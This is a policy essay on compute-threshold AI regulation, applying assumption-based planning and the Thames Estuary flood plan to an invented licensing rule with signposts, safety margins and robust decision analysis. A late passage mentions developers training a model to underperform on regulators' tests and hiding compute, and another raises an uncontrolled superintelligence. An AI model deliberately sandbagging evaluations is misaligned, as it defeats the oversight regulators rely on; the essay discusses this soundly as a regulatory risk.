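Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They expect the restrictions to do little harm outside AI but accept that they might have to be broad within it. Their definition of the methods used to create leading models includes architectures, data selection, tokenizers and training algorithms, which make up a large share of the field. Barnett acknowledges that such limits would delay the benefits of AI as well as the dangers.

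According to Ansari, critics warn that compute controls could protect established companies and suppress academic and open-source research. Authoritarian governments could also misuse these controls. These objections are stronger against a treaty that also tracks researchers. Puri, one of the critics Ansari cites, argues that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Mueller, another critic cited, thinks that governing AI compute would require total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

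The draft would disadvantage some countries more than others. Those that make or own few chips would have little influence over the rules, and the draft gives the final say to the United States and China. The United States would also give up its lead in AI.

The legal precedents are not entirely reassuring. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996.

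Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. If the superintelligence obeyed nobody, the result could be extinction. Either possibility gives someone who thinks superintelligence may be close a strong reason to accept the restrictions. Someone who thinks it is remote would see decades of restrictions on ordinary research to prevent an event that was unlikely anyway.

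## How planners can prepare for failed assumptions

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what would show that a plan had stopped working. Military and flood planners prepare for a plan to fail by listing its assumptions, deciding in advance which events would prove them wrong, and working out what they would do next.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND, a non-profit research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which had been planning up to thirty years ahead by projecting trends. Trends are a poor guide when the future is very uncertain, so planners using this method start from an existing plan and look for what would make it fail (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, *Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993).

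Planners first list the plan's assumptions, which are the claims about the future that it depends on. Organisations leave many of these unstated, so planners have to look for them in documents and interviews. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change a lot if it proved false. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* calls such assumptions "load-bearing". For example, the price of chips is load-bearing in a rule that counts spending, but not in one that counts FLOP.

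The next step is to find which of these assumptions could fail within the planning period. The Army, for example, had assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. An invasion, a request from European governments to leave, American public opinion, or the disappearance of the Soviet threat could have ended that. Planners would once have been tempted to dismiss the last of these as too unlikely, so Dewar and colleagues advise against ruling out possibilities early.

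To stop experts from extending current trends, the team asked 16 of them to imagine they had slept for thirty years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before advising the Army, and the team could see from the questions which changes the experts thought mattered. All 16 worked at RAND, though almost half were serving officers. A regulator could try the same exercise with AI researchers, who might ask whether the best models were still transformers.

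Planners then choose signposts, events or measurements that show an assumption is becoming less likely to hold. A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. Political signposts are often unclear. For example, one Army plan assumed that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper, which no single United Nations mission would have disproved. Technical signposts are usually clearer, because an army has to demonstrate a new weapon before using it widely. AI developers give less warning, since they can adopt a new method without showing it to anyone.

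The last two steps produce shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action is meant to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better. The research limits in MIRI's treaty are shaping actions because they are meant to stop the compute requirement from falling. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, like clearing space indoors before a picnic in case it rains. Screening synthetic DNA orders is a hedge in case a threshold misses a dangerous model.

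The oil company Shell used signposts and hedges when it considered building a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project depended on high gas prices, which might fall if Western Europe bought more Soviet gas. As a signpost, Shell's planners watched for reformers gaining power in Moscow, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev. As a hedge, the company cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues take this account from Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, and it describes a single success recalled afterwards.

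Planners cannot carry out every hedge at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a test for which ones to start now. If a signpost would give enough warning for the hedge to work, planners can wait for the signpost. If the warning would come too late, they should consider acting now. If there would be no warning, they can wait only if the hedge would still help after the assumption had failed.

### The Thames Estuary plan

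Adaptive pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed for water management, arranges actions in a sequence. Each action works only until conditions reach a certain point, so planners identify which actions could come next and how early they would have to start each one.

England's Environment Agency took this approach to London's tidal flood defences in a plan first published in 2012. The plan fixes how high the walls must be but not when the work must be done, so the agency can do the same work earlier if the sea rises faster than expected. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators that the agency uses to decide when to act, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. The agency checks the indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

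Another indicator is how often the agency closes the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river. The limit is an average of 50 closures a year, because staff need time between closures to maintain the gates. If the agency raises the walls upstream, it can let higher tides through and close the barrier less often.

The first full review found that the local sea level had risen by 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but they vary so much naturally that the Environment Agency could not tell whether the increase would last, so it decided to collect more data. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the new deadlines.

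| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also found that it had underestimated the time needed to plan the downstream defences, and it now allows 10 to 15 years instead of five. It kept every option for the barrier open because a new analysis found that the options differed less in their costs and benefits than previously estimated.

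The 2070 date is already in doubt. Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the agency was closing the gates more often than anticipated. The IET, an engineering institution, gave the expected cost as at least £20 billion. The 2023 plan allows thirty years between the decision and a working barrier. If the replacement takes that long, officials would need to decide by 2030 to meet a 2060 deadline, and should have decided by 2020 to meet a 2050 one. The agency was monitoring closures all along, but tracking a well-chosen indicator did not prevent a late surprise.

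The Environment Agency also can't carry out the whole plan by itself, since it owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences. AI regulators would have similar trouble with chips and models in other countries, and they would have much less time. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold in the five years between checks on the Thames.

### Signposts for an invented licensing rule

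Suppose a country requires a licence, from 1 January 2027, for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The aim is to stop anyone from releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Officials believe training such a model currently takes 10²⁶ FLOP if the model answers at ordinary length, so the threshold has a tenfold safety margin. They need a year to change the threshold.

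Officials check what developers report against a register of sites with at least 2,000 H100 chips. At half their rated speed, that many chips perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. A government testing institute also records how two reference models, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, score on a private set of tests.

The table lists one signpost for each of the four assumptions behind the rule. Officials review each one every six months after the first date.

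| Assumption | Signpost | Observer | Action | First review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability needs a minimum of training compute | A model trained below 10²⁵ FLOP matches the 3 × 10²⁵ reference model | The testing institute | Lower the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 April 2027 |
| That compute needs a large, recognisable cluster | Someone trains a 10²⁴ FLOP model across sites with fewer than 2,000 H100s each | Engineers who run the chip register | Register every site with 200 or more H100s | 1 May 2027 |
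| Capability is mostly fixed when training ends | A model trained below 10²⁵ FLOP matches the 10²⁶ reference model by using 100 times the usual number of tokens | The testing institute | Make companies that host the model check customers who buy very large amounts of inference | 1 June 2027 |
| Change is slow enough to follow | The compute needed to match a reference model falls more than 4.6-fold in a year, or a review is three months late | The national audit office | Let the regulator change the threshold at once and consult afterwards | 1 July 2027 |

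If a change happens just after a review, officials might need six months to notice it and another twelve to revise the threshold. A tenfold margin lasts those 18 months only if the yearly fall is less than 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6-fold.

The first signpost appears when about half of the safety margin is gone. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the remaining margin lasts about 13 months, just long enough to change the threshold if the institute notices the signpost immediately. If the requirement falls 60-fold a year, the remaining margin lasts three and a half months.

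The second signpost should give more warning because it is set at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. That is about 17 times the compute that startups' distributed runs have probably used so far. The signpost would miss an unfamiliar chip design, so officials might add another for chips that the register doesn't recognise, triggered, for example, when those chips reach 5% of sales.

The other two signposts may have appeared by the time the rule takes effect. A model just below the threshold might match the 10²⁶ reference model on the first day, because longer inference can already make up for a tenfold difference in training compute on some benchmarks. Three of the five published efficiency estimates compared earlier are above 4.6-fold a year. By Dewar's test, officials should write the customer checks and the power to make fast changes into the original rule instead of waiting for either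 signpost.

### Choosing a safety margin

Officials who assume that efficiency improves 3-fold every year would think a tenfold margin was more than enough. The table shows the results for other published rates.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | How long a tenfold margin lasts | Margin needed for 18 months | Threshold with that margin (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 5 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
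| 6-fold | 15 months | 15 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 64 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 465 | 2.2 × 10²³ |

The rates differ by a factor of 20, but the thresholds differ by a factor of about 90 because the error compounds over 18 months. A planner can also give each rate a probability. If the true rate could be anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold, with every doubling equally likely, the tenfold margin has about a 15% chance of lasting 18 months. For a 90% chance, the margin would have to be about 300-fold. These probabilities are arbitrary, and the highest rate includes models that learned from stronger ones. But officials who used only the 3-fold rate would not have noticed any risk. Cotra's Biological Anchors used fixed growth rates, which hid the chance of an early date in the same way.

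Robust decision making lets planners vary several assumptions together without first agreeing on probabilities. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a combination of assumption-based planning, scenarios and computer modelling. Analysts start with a plan, simulate it in many futures, and look for what the futures in which it fails have in common. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls this running the analysis "backward". Analysts then change the plan and test it again.

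A small version for the licensing rule needs only eight futures. The compute requirement falls 3-, 6-, 16- or 60-fold a year, and longer inference either saves no training compute or saves a factor of ten. The rule succeeds if the dangerous model stays above the threshold until officials next correct the figure. In symbols, with g as the yearly fall, T as the years between corrections, I as the saving from inference and M as the safety margin, it succeeds when:

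g^T × I < M

| Time between corrections | Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (M = 10) | Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP (M = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Succeeds in 1 of 8 futures | Succeeds in 4 of 8 |
| 12 months | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 6 months | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

If officials keep the original threshold, the rule fails in every future where inference saves a factor of ten, however quickly they work. If they lower the threshold but keep the original timetable, it still fails in half of the futures. The rule succeeds in all eight only if they lower the threshold and make corrections every six months. Officials can conclude that they need both changes, even if they can't agree on the efficiency rate.

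A real study would also consider the burden of licensing models that few people consider dangerous. Dozens of existing models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and most of their successors would need licences. The result also depends on which futures the analysts include. All six versions of the rule would fail if the analysts added a future in which a new architecture cut the compute requirement a thousandfold.

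### False alarms and missing data

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, four signposts checked twice a year have a 34% chance of producing at least one in a year and a 71% chance over three years. Each one might bring dozens of harmless models under the rule, and after a few false alarms, developers and politicians would stop taking the signposts seriously.

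The institute could repeat a test a month later with fresh questions before anyone acts. If the two tests' errors were independent, this would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 2% a year. They might not be, because a model trained on similar questions would do well both times. The delay is acceptable because even at a rate of 60-fold a year, the requirement falls by a factor of only 1.4 in a month.

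Even with accurate signposts, companies could find it hard to plan around the rule. To keep a tenfold margin while the requirement fell threefold a year, officials would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 to about 10²³ in 2031. A small company might start a project that needed no licence and then need one before finishing it. Officials could reduce this problem by announcing a schedule, such as a threefold cut every January, and departing from it only in response to a signpost. They would again be relying on a forecast between reviews, but they would have committed to checking it.

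Missing data may be the most serious practical weakness. The first signpost depends on the training compute of models just below the threshold, which developers often don't publish. Epoch AI's evidence on GPT-4.5 left a 4.6-fold range in the chip time used, which is wider than the threefold change the signpost is supposed to detect. The regulator could require compute figures from any developer whose model matches a reference model, and treat a developer that refuses as over the threshold. This would work for companies that want to sell in the country, but not for an anonymous group that posts its model's parameters online.

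Developers also have reasons to hide a signpost. A company could train its model to do badly on the institute's tests, or report only the compute used in the final training run. Dewar and colleagues warned planners about deliberate deception and suggested that someone outside the planning organisation may be better placed to watch some signposts. The table therefore assigns the fourth signpost to the audit office, since a regulator would be slow to report that its own review was late.

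No review can detect a sudden jump from a new architecture in time, and Barnett warns that it may be impossible to know when governments are about to permanently lose control. Officials also need protections that don't depend on a warning, such as DNA screening and company-wide duties.

### Use in practice

Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that even following a plan for years would not prove it unless someone ran a competing plan alongside. They propose to judge a method by whether planners find it useful, and count theirs a success because Army planners had used it. That is weak evidence, since people can like a method that does not improve their decisions. The Thames plan has no competing plan to compare it with either, but it does show that an agency can move a deadline by 15 years based on its measurements without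 starting the whole plan again.

Parts of these methods appear in AI policy. Under Al Ramiah and colleagues' 2025 proposal for an international regime, experts would revise the threshold when a model matched earlier ones with less compute, which would effectively serve as a signpost. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to keep the Act's threshold up to date, but does not name a measurement that would oblige it to act. The Commission plans to collect developers' forecasts, which could give it earlier warning.

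Goemans and colleagues call for better ways to measure and forecast the capability that users add after training, which a regulator would need for the third signpost. Most current models keep the same parameters after release, but the researchers also describe work on models that keep learning as people use them. Such models would require a new signpost, because a test done at release would be out of date within a few months. Officials would also have to decide how much of that learning counted as training.

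California has a fixed date but no signpost. The state department that advises the legislature each year could include a numerical signpost in its advice and say what it would recommend if the signpost were reached before the next report.
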